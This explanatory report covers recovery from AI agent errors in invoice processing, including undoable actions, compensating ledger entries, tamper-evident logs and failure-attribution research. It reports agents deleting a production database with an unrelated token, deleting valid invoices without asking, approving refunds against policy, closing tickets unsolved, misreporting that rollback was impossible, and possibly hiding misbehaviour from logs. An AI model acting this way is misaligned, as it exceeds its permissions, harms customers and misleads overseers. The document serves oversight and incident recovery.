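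Before anyone corrects a record, someone should save the traces, the prompt, the model version and the affected records as they are. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating faulty material and recording what came from it before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this evidence. In at least 20% of the trials in which Kaya and colleagues' agents caused damage, the agents left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns before they could report it.

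If a wrong payment has just gone out, the company should tell the bank first, since money is easier to recover before the recipient moves it. Payables staff need to know not to rely on the agent's recent work, and the financial controller needs to know about the error because they may be about to close the month's books. The company should also tell the agent's vendor, whose other customers may have the same fault. Suppliers whose payments are on hold will want a new payment date. Liability law determines whether the company also owes them compensation.

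### Which actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agent actions into five classes according to what recovery would take. One class covers actions that change nothing, such as reading an invoice. The other four apply to the invoice agent as follows:

| Class | What recovery takes | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Putting back the earlier state | A draft entry, or a scheduled payment that the bank has not sent |
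| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | A posted entry, or a duplicate payment that the supplier will credit against its next bill |
| Hard to recover | Outside help or open-ended effort | A payment to the wrong supplier, which disputes the refund |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | An email that discloses one supplier's prices to another, or a deletion without a backup |

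Under this definition, an action is restorable only if the company has a full record of the earlier state, can restore it without anyone else's help, and knows that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A draft entry usually meets these conditions, but a price list the agent has sent to a competitor doesn't, even if the company has a perfect backup.

An action can't be classified by its name alone, because the same action may be reversible in one program and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain form, Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. Classification also involves judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help and agreed with only 75. The disagreements were mostly because Sufi thought recovery would be harder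 than the label indicated. A company should therefore test recovery on its own systems before it relies on a label.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Reversal of outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files in an agent's workspace but does not undo requests the agent has already sent to outside services. Rewinding the invoice agent might therefore remove its record of a payment without recovering the money, which would leave the company worse off.

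### Reversing a duplicate payment

A compensating transaction is a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Accountants use it because deleting a posted entry would leave the ledger in conflict with the bank statement and hide what happened. Every ledger entry has two equal sides, a debit to one account and a credit to another. Debits increase costs, bank balances and amounts due to the company, and credits increase what it owes. For the duplicate, the entries are:

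| Event | Debit $1,200 | Credit $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent records "invoice 7781" | Packaging costs | Owed to suppliers |
| Bank sends the payment | Owed to suppliers | Bank |
| Clerk corrects the error | Refund due from supplier | Packaging costs |
| Supplier repays | Bank | Refund due from supplier |

After the last entry, all four accounts have the balances they would have had without the duplicate, although the company went without the money for weeks. If the supplier credits the next invoice instead of repaying, the last debit goes to "owed to suppliers", which reduces what the company owes on that invoice by $1,200. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company eventually writes the refund off as a loss.

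The correction becomes harder when later steps have relied on the wrong payment. Suppose the carton supplier gives a 2% rebate to customers who spend more than $50,000 a year. The company has actually spent $49,200, but the duplicate payment raises the total to $50,400 and the agent claims a rebate of $1,008. Recovering the $1,200 leaves that claim in place, so a clerk has to withdraw it too. If last month's books have closed, the clerk would normally post a correction this small in the current month. Any report that managers have already used would still overstate last month's packaging costs by $1,200.

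Software designers handle such chains with a method called a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long process into small transactions and gives each one a compensating operation that reverses it. If the invoice process records each step and its reversal, a clerk can start with the rebate claim and work back to the original entry. The paper criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the right reversal and its inputs, because the model can make these up. Writing the reversals in advance is safer, and accounts payable has few enough steps to make this practical.

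Restoring the whole ledger from Monday's backup would erase every valid entry made since then. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of restore on text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved file erased that person's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

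Other agents may act while the correction is under way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of rollback. For example, the supplier's billing agent might detect the overpayment and credit $1,200 to the next invoice just as a clerk obtains a refund. The company would then have recovered the money twice and owe the supplier $1,200.

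An agent can also create an error by correcting something that was not wrong. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, Aaron Harris of the software company Sage describes a test agent that kept books for a fictional company. It received two invoices from one vendor for the same amount on the same day, treated them as duplicates and deleted one without asking. Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, had an agent that mistook a customer's unusual but valid purchases for duplicates and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. The agent could only read the payment data, so it issued no refunds. A person should confirm that a payment is a duplicate before reversing it, because reversing a valid payment creates a new error to find and correct.

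### Searching for other affected cases

A clerk noticed the duplicate by chance, and the same fault has probably affected other invoices. A look-back is a search for all the affected invoices. The agent handles about 333 invoices a day, averaged over a 30-day month, so a fault that was live for 14 days could have affected about 4,700. Reviewing all 4,700 at $6 each would cost about $28,000.

Traces and version records can reduce that number considerably. Suppose the engineer discovers that a new version of the invoice reader sometimes turns a 3 into an 8 on scanned pages. The company can then narrow the search step by step:

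| Step | Evidence | Invoices left |
|---|---|---|
| Processed during the 14 days | Ledger | 4,700 |
| Read by the new version, which handled half of the invoices for six days and all of them for eight | Version records | 3,700 |
| Arrived as scans, not electronic files | Traces | 1,100 |
| Have an 8 in the recorded number | Traces | 400 |

Checking 400 recorded invoice numbers against the scans, at about two minutes each, takes 13 hours and costs $600. Suppose clerks find 30 misread numbers, of which 4 led to duplicate payments totalling $4,800. The other 26 caused no loss, but they need correcting too. If the supplier resends one of those invoices and the agent reads the number correctly, the duplicate check will find no match and the company will pay again.

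Filtering for 8s will miss errors if the diagnosis is incomplete, for example if the new reader also confuses 1 and 7. The company can test for this by checking a random 299 of the 4,300 invoices it excluded, at a cost of about $450. If none has a misread number, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the excluded invoices do, or at most about 43. It should also check invoices from a few days before the supposed start of the fault. If the company stores traces for only seven days, it can't use them to narrow the first week's invoices and has to examine many more originals.

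Correcting the invoices doesn't correct everything the agent derived from them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends an inventory of the agent's memory, summaries, search indexes, workflow rules and cached plans, and of outputs that have left the system. For the invoice agent, this might include the supplier's spending history and a stored note that the supplier "often issues similar invoices". The inventory should record what staff checked and what they couldn't reach. A test run afterwards can show whether the error returns through a copy they missed.

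### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

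The agent needed a token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the recent backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

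On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing newer clients whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

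The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, more than 30 hours earlier, and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry give 24 April. However, Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would make it the 25th.

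The accounts disagree more seriously about how much data was recovered. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treated everything since the three-month-old backup as permanently lost. By 27 April, however, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. But The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent's Confession After Deleting a Firm's Entire Database* (2026), published on 29 April, reported "significant data gaps", and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* refers to significant data loss.

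The reports of lasting loss match what Crane wrote on Saturday, before the recovery. Crane later confirmed that the data was back, despite having every reason to object if Railway's claim was false. PocketOS probably recovered all or nearly all of it, although the evidence comes only from the two companies. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes, but that counts from when Cooper and Crane got in touch. By then the rental firms had been without complete records for most of a weekend. Any bookings they had entered in the meantime would also have had to be merged into Friday's database.

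Crane blamed Cursor for breaking its own safety rules, and Railway for deleting without confirmation, keeping backups with the data and issuing tokens with unlimited powers. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Abdelwahab concedes that although narrower tokens existed, Railway's process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the older command that the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

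Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science cautions against treating this reply as a sign of understanding, because a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The reply is a useful lead, but investigators would need the trace to establish why the agent acted.

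On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion was hard to recover but not irreversible, though Crane could not have known that on Saturday. Kaya and colleagues describe two similar cases in which the data also survived somewhere the agent could not reach. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building and then said a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data a day later from a snapshot it held internally.

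Kaya and colleagues also ran 22 scripted mistakes against four database systems. The minimum backup setup that each system's makers recommend recovered every protected row. Backups stored beside the data did much worse in a separate test with live agents. Agents permanently destroyed protected rows in 392 trials, and in 215 of those they destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. This happened partly because one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. A company should keep at least one backup outside the agent's permissions and practise restoring it, so it knows before an incident how long recovery takes.

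### Support tickets closed too early

PocketOS knew about its loss within minutes, but some errors take longer to notice. In Accounting Today, Kacee Johnson of the AI Native Accounting Foundation describes AI support agents at some technology companies that closed customer tickets without solving the problem or asking the customer. The companies counted these tickets as successes, and nobody found out until the customers came back, usually angrier. Johnson does not name the companies or say how many tickets were involved, so her account does not show how common such errors are.

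Reopening a ticket takes seconds, but it doesn't restore the time the customer lost. If a customer reported a faulty product and the return period ended while the ticket was closed, the company has to make an exception or offer something else. The company should review every ticket that the agent closed without the customer's confirmation, because customers who gave up and went to a competitor will not complain.

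Refunds are harder to take back. Digital Today reports that an IBM executive described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. Stopping such an agent prevents further refunds, but customers may already have spent the money, and asking for it back could lose the company goodwill worth more than the sum it recovers. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on AI coding work and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. A faulty invoice agent running for that long would have processed about 50,000 invoices, and most of the wrong payments would have left the bank long before anyone could cancel them.

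## Reconstructing the run and finding the cause

The clerk who found the duplicate payment of invoice 7731 does not know why it happened. The search for other affected invoices also depended on an engineer's diagnosis of the new invoice reader. To make such a diagnosis, an engineer has to reconstruct the run from its records and then find the step that caused the error.

### Five conditions for a usable record

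An agent that misread a scan may read it correctly the second time, so running it again may not reproduce the failure. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the engineer then can't tell whether the failure came from a real defect, chance variation in the model's output or something in the agent's environment. The record of the original run may be the only evidence of what happened.

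*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet to support a defensible conclusion about a run. Each condition corresponds to a question that an investigator has to answer.

| Condition | Question | A record of the duplicate payment that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a search for earlier payments but not which invoice number the agent searched for |
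| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows one approval but omits that another clerk had already rejected the payment |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with policy? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the payment program but not the agent or person that used it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Anyone with access to the database can edit the log |

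Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways, by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields the log preserves for each action. Suppose the invoice agent takes eight actions and the log lists all eight, but keeps only four of the ten fields needed to reconstruct each one. The log scores 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second. A company that only counts logged events would think its records were complete.

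The lifecycle coverage condition concerns retries, rejections and handovers. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version and that the agent reworded the email and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those events, nobody can tell a clean run from one in which the agent got around the check. A gap in the log can also mean either that an event did not happen or that the system did not record it. Marking the start and end of each phase would help distinguish the two.

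Checking the record against a policy can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the log format lacks a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule can't be determined for any run, however many events the log contains. The invoice company requires a clerk's approval for payments above $850. Without an approval field in the log, it couldn't check whether any of the month's 2,500 payments above that amount followed the rule.

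*Auditable Agents* is a position paper and doesn't test whether companies with such records diagnose failures better, but it does show that keeping good records takes little processing time. In one test, a program that checked each tool call before it ran and then wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. If the invoice agent makes 80,000 log entries a month, that adds about 11 minutes of processing. The program recorded which component carried out each action, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it.

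### A log entry for one payment

The agent's run on the second copy of invoice 7731 might consist of eight logged steps: read the invoice, fetch the order, fetch the receipt, compare them, search for an earlier payment, request approval, schedule the payment and report the result. The entry for the seventh step could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Run 20418, step 7, Tuesday 10:42:07 |
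| Agent | Invoice agent 01, using its own account |
| Authorising person | Payables clerk 14, who approved at 10:41:50 |
| Basis of authority | Payment rules, version 6, set by the head of accounts payable |
| Versions | Model 4.2, invoice reader 3.1, standing prompt 14, written procedure 9 |
| Tool call | Schedule payment: carton supplier, invoice 7781, $1,200, due on the 30th |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference 88102 |
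| Relied on | Step 1 (invoice number), step 5 (no earlier payment), step 6 (approval) |
| Previous hash | d20a |
| Hash of this entry | b7f3 |

The version numbers let the engineer test whether failures began with an update, but they are useful only if the company also keeps the text of each old prompt and procedure. Most traces lack the "relied on" line. According to Nian and colleagues, a trace usually records what each step did but not what it depended on, so investigators have to infer the connections.

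Nothing in this entry looks wrong. The agent had a matching order, a clerk's approval and a search that found no earlier payment, and every step after the first used the number 7781. The engineer can find the error only by comparing the first step with the scanned invoice, so the company has to keep the scan, or a reliable reference to it, with the trace.

When a run uses components from several vendors, their logs also have to be compatible. Huo and colleagues describe OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for labelling model calls and tool calls so that one program can read traces from different systems. Nian and colleagues cite a method for tracing text to the agent that wrote it when logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments correctly. The method has to be running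 before the failure, though, and it can't show whether an action complied with policy.

### How chained hashes expose tampering

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and any change to the data gives a different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's code from the entry's own content together with the previous entry's code. Real codes from the common SHA-256 method have 64 characters, but four are enough to show the idea:

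| Step | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Search for payment of invoice 7781: none found | 91c4 | 4c1e |
| 6 | Clerk 14 approves | 4c1e | d20a |
| 7 | Schedule $1,200 for invoice 7781 | d20a | b7f3 |

Suppose someone at the vendor wants to hide the misreading and changes 7781 to 7731 in step 5. An investigator who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, 08be. The entry and step 6 both still show 4c1e, which reveals that someone altered step 5. If that person also replaces the stored hash in step 5 with 08be, it no longer matches the 4c1e recorded in step 6.

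A person with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from step 5 onwards and leave a consistent chain. They could also delete the last few entries, since no later hash depends on them. To guard against both, the company can send the latest hash each evening to someone outside the system, such as its external auditor. A rewritten chain would no longer produce the hash that the auditor holds.

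Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log doesn't allow deletion or reordering, a hash-chained log links the entries, and a signed log adds a digital signature that an outsider can verify without trusting the company's system. Anyone who has the secret key can forge a signature, so neither the agent nor the people who configure it should have access to the key. None of these levels shows that an entry was true when the program wrote it, so the log of the duplicate payment could be intact and still contain the wrong invoice number.

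### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The agent's explanation of why it paid twice would have the same weakness as the PocketOS agent's confession. The model would generate it from the same record the investigator has, often from only part of that record, and nothing guarantees that the explanation would match the computation that produced the original step.

Step 5 shows that the invoice agent checked for an earlier payment, but under the wrong number. When asked about the error, the agent might still reply, "I failed to check for an earlier payment." An engineer who believed this would add an instruction to look for duplicates, which would not stop the next misread invoice. The wording of the question can also steer the answer. "Why did you ignore the duplicate rule?" presupposes that the agent ignored it, and a model may well accept that premise.

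Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because it at least comes from the time of the decision. But it is incomplete, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An agent could also leave a misleading record. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record them as critical to security. Rein adds that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. The invoice agent isn't hiding its misreading, but the precaution takes little effort. A separate program should write the log from the actual calls and replies, and the agent should have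 no permission to change it.

### Methods for finding the decisive step

Failure attribution is the search for the step or component that caused a failure. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the duplicate payment, the failure is visible at step 7, but the decisive error is the misreading in step 1.

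An engineer can read an eight-step invoice run in a few minutes, but other traces are far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. People need a model's help to read a log of that size, but the conclusions can vary with the choice of model and instructions. *Transect* therefore links each of the model's labels to the part of the transcript it is based on, so that a reviewer can check the label.

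Research on automatic attribution usually starts with Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the groups in 126 of the runs, which average nine steps, and people designed the agent systems in the other 58, which average 29. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) says the original study reported accuracies in identifying the decisive step of 25.5% on the shorter runs and 8.8% on the longer ones.

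Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error in a log. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and picks the step. The log includes every consequence of the error, but the model can miss a small detail in a long text. In step-by-step search, the model goes through the log in order and judges at each step whether the error has occurred. It may stop at a harmless slip because it hasn't yet read what follows. In binary search, the model picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. A 29-step run takes about five choices, but one wrong choice sends the search to the wrong place. If each choice is independently right 80% of the time, all five are right only 33% of the time.

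A dependency graph shows which steps used the results of which others, information that was missing from most logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to build one in stages. It first links each request to its reply, then each piece of information to the later steps that used it. Next, the model lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces how each one affected the outcome. Finally, it compares these steps and picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

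In one of their examples, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table in step 12, another left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings in step 16, and the answer in step 19 was five instead of six. The graph connects these three steps. *Demon Slayer* is in the table from step 12 but not in the comparison, so the error must be in step 16. For the duplicate payment, a graph would connect the payment in step 7 to the search in step 5, and that search to the number read in step 1. The engineer would then know to check that number against the scan, without rereading the order and the receipt.

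Deng and colleagues ran all four methods on Who&When with the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| Dependency graph | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The last column makes every method look better than it is. In a nine-step run, always guessing step 5 gets within three steps of seven of the nine possible answers. The exact-step figures are more informative, and the graph has a large advantage on them. It isn't necessarily the best method available, because *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the highest step accuracy among the methods it compares, on both parts of Who&When.

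Better models also help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent commercial models to identify the decisive step. GPT-5.6 Terra was most accurate on the shorter runs (52.4%) and Opus 4.8 on the longer ones (39.3%). The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little. But across both sets, GPT-5.6 Terra was right about 47% of the time, not far below the dependency graph's result with a different model on the full benchmark.

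Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models encode more about the failing step than their answers reveal. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For Qwen 7B on the shorter runs, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of cases, while the best method of asking the model directly found it in 14.3%. A company that buys access to a closed model can't use this technique because it can't see the activations. Training the classifier also requires failures whose cause is already known.

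#### Planted errors are easier to find

The highest scores come from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, in which researchers inserted the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed run by their wording. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with inserted errors. For natural failures, the figures were 27.1% in one benchmark of 218 runs and 37.5% in another of 126.

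The difference may arise partly because inserted errors leave traces of their own. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, the program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors, so it was evidently using something other than the subject matter of the steps. When they tested it on types of agent system absent from its training, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step.

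A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore test it on the company's own past failures, not on planted errors. It can also have the tool list several likely steps instead of one. The right step was among the program's top three suggestions in 77.8% of the 126 natural failures, so a short list would save an engineer much of the reading even when the first suggestion is wrong.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

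The methods so far infer the cause from the log, but an engineer can also test it by replaying the run. The engineer sets up a copy of the systems with real payments disabled, restores the records to their state before the run, and feeds the agent the recorded results up to the suspected step. They then replace that step's result with the correct one and let the agent continue.

If the engineer changes 7781 to 7731 in step 1, the search in step 5 finds the earlier payment and the agent puts the invoice on hold, so the misreading passes the test as a cause. If the engineer fetches the receipt again in step 3, the agent still pays, so the test doesn't identify the receipt as a cause.

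In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay helps to find the cause of a failure. They collected 307 failures from ten workflows built on Dify and Coze, two platforms for assembling agents from ready-made blocks, or nodes. A model first used the log and the workflow's settings to pick a few suspect nodes. The system then corrected one node's output at a time, reran the workflow, and identified the earliest node whose correction made the run succeed. The reruns raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.8%.

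In 32% of the failures in their data, the problem appeared at a different node from the one that caused it, so an engineer who repaired the node where it appeared would have repaired the wrong one. The share was about 40% when the cause lay in a model or agent node and 45% when it lay in a node that controls the order of work. In more than a tenth of the failures, the distance between cause and symptom exceeded 40% of the workflow's length. All but 14 of the failures came from the researchers' own test runs, on tasks such as travel planning and program repair, so the shares could differ in accounts payable.

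Chance makes a replay harder to interpret. If the agent misreads the scan in only 30% of attempts, an unchanged rerun will succeed 70% of the time, so a single success after a correction proves very little. The engineer could run the original and corrected versions 20 times each. If the original fails 6 times and the corrected version never fails, the correction probably matters, because if it had no effect, all six failures would fall among the original runs only about 1% of the time.

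Several corrections may prevent the same failure. The company would also have avoided the duplicate if the search in step 5 had looked for the supplier and amount instead of the invoice number, or if the clerk had rejected the payment in step 6. Choosing the earliest error is a convention that suits an engineer who wants to repair the reader, but a manager who wants to prevent all duplicates, including those that suppliers cause, would do better to change the search. Naagarajan and Streif cite a benchmark in which 81% of 143 traces contain more than one labelled error, with an average of four per trace.

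### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif question what the published accuracy figures measure. They collected failed runs in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and tested methods that read the run against a rule that always names the last step as the cause without reading the run.

| Runs | Failures | Always the last step | Method that reads the run |
|---|---|---|---|
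| Retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 96% | 12% |
| Airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Airline, Gemma 27B | 27 | 41% | 44% |
| Airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | 15% | 32% |

The rule does so well on the first three sets because of how the labels were assigned. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct result. In most failures they found none, because the agent hadn't done anything harmful but had stopped too early or handed the customer to a person. By convention, the label in those runs marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

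Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures in this way, and replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of them, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the retailer. When they scored only the confirmed cases, the labelled steps were in the middle of the runs, and rules that look only at position did hardly better than chance. The 67% to 96% therefore largely reflects labelling conventions and is very weak evidence of where agents go wrong.

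Some of the other methods' poor results have the same cause. One judge model identified the labelled step in 41% of the Llama 8B airline failures. After Naagarajan and Streif instructed it to pick the step where the agent gave up if the agent had simply stopped, it matched the label in 85%. The judge had interpreted the runs reasonably well but had been picking an earlier cause, which is arguably what an engineer would want.

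They propose reporting each method's gain over the best simple rule, whether that is always picking the first, middle or last step. Suppose the invoice company has diagnosed 50 past failures, and the last step caused 30 of them. A tool that names the right step in 32 cases is 64% accurate, but it beats the simple rule by only 4 percentage points, or two failures, which could easily be luck.

Some published results hold up after the correction. On the shorter Who&When runs, always naming the first step scores 15.9%, while the best published system that Naagarajan and Streif cite reaches 51.6%. On the longer runs, always naming the last step scores 12%, which is better than the original study's 8.8%, but a later system reaches 28%. In Naagarajan and Streif's own audit, six of 30 comparisons showed a gain that survived statistical correction. All six involved finding errors in mathematical solutions,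 not in agents' traces.

The 11.1% figure is the share of failures with a point of no return, which is a narrower category than failures with a cause. Suppose the agent misunderstands a supplier's note, puts a valid invoice on hold and never comes back to it. No step made payment impossible, so this kind of replay would confirm no decisive step. But correcting the misunderstanding and running the agent again would show that it caused the failure. In the duplicate payment, the point of no return is the payment, while the earliest error is the misread number. The company needs to find the point of no return to know when it could still have stopped the loss, and the earliest error to prevent another one.

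The share of failures with a point of no return also varies widely. It was 87.4% among GPT-4.1's failures in simulated telecom support and 7.6% in a set of programming tasks. Most of the agents in the study were small open models, which may give up more often than the systems a company would buy. But a company that uses an agent to process invoices can't assume its agent rarely gives up, since the agent can easily end a run by putting an invoice on hold. Before the company evaluates a diagnostic tool, it should count how many of its failures were wrong actions and how many were unfinished work.

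### Sorting causes

Once the engineer knows where a run went wrong, they need to find out why. Ma and colleagues group causes by where they arise. Agent-level causes include a model's limited knowledge, poor reasoning and badly designed prompts. Structure-level causes are flaws in how the workflow connects its parts, such as a missing check on an input. Platform-level causes include network faults and unavailable services. Agent-level causes were the most common in their data.

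Locating an error and finding its cause turned out to be separate problems. Given only the trace and the workflow's settings, a model named the right cause in 9.6% of failures. Telling it the error's location raised that to 22.8%, and giving it the list of possible causes instead raised it to 27.4%. With both, it reached 45.6%, still less than half. A company could give its engineers a similar list, and should have a person confirm the cause before anyone changes the agent.

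*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) adds a separate label for responsibility, which attributes each failure to the agent, to something outside it, or to a mixture of the two. It then records the type of failure, the stage of the work and the ability involved. For example, if the invoice agent's request to the purchasing system for an order fails, and the agent keeps repeating the request and ignores the error message, the failure is the agent's. If the request was valid but the purchasing system's interface had changed overnight, the cause is external. The logs could look almost the same at first, but only the agent's own failure requires a change to the agent.

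Li and colleagues classified 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The papers focused on planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports mostly concerned execution, tools and infrastructure. Both collections are skewed, because researchers write about what interests them and programmers report what they can see. A company that relied on its engineers' fault reports would probably learn much more about failed connections than about its agents' poor judgment.

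People also disagree about these labels. When two people independently coded 150 of the GitHub failures, their agreement was 0.71 on responsibility and 0.65 on the type of failure, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for spotting patterns across hundreds of failures, but a single contested case deserves a second opinion.

### The wrong step and the responsible person

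Suppose the purchasing manager asks the policy editor to add a line to the invoice procedure: "Accept minor freight charges that are not on the order." The manager means charges under $20. An invoice then arrives for $1,200 of cartons plus $60 for freight. In step 4, the agent compares the invoice with the order and accepts the $60 as minor because it is only about 5% of the bill. Over a month, it accepts 150 freight charges between $20 and $100, which average $55 and total $8,250.

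Every method of failure attribution would correctly point to step 4. If the engineer corrects that step in a replay, the agent puts the invoice on hold. The engineer can instead change the procedure to "accept freight charges of up to $20". The agent then gets step 4 right on this invoice and the other 149. A method that can return only a step number can't identify the instruction, because the instruction isn't a step in the run. Ma and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a travel planner ignored travel time when it divided up the task. The user traced the bad itinerary to the planning agent, and then to a prompt that hadn't told the agent which constraints to respect.

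The same wrong step can come from different people's mistakes. The engineer can distinguish them by changing one thing at a time:

| What the procedure said | What fixes step 4 in a replay | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor freight charges" | Clearer wording | The policy editor, who wrote the line, and the financial controller, who is accountable for the procedure |
| "Up to $20", with a new model version | The previous model version | The vendor, and whoever approved the update at the company |
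| "Up to $20", but the currency converter turned $60 into $6 | The correct amount | The automation engineer, who maintains the conversion rules |

In the first case, the policy editor might object that any sensible clerk would have asked what "minor" meant. The company can check by giving the old wording and the same invoice to several clerks. If most also accept $60, the wording is the problem. If most ask, the agent's failure to ask also contributed, and Li and colleagues' "mixed" label fits better. The head of accounts payable, who is accountable for the standing prompt, would then share responsibility, because the prompt did not tell the agent to refer unclear rules to a person.

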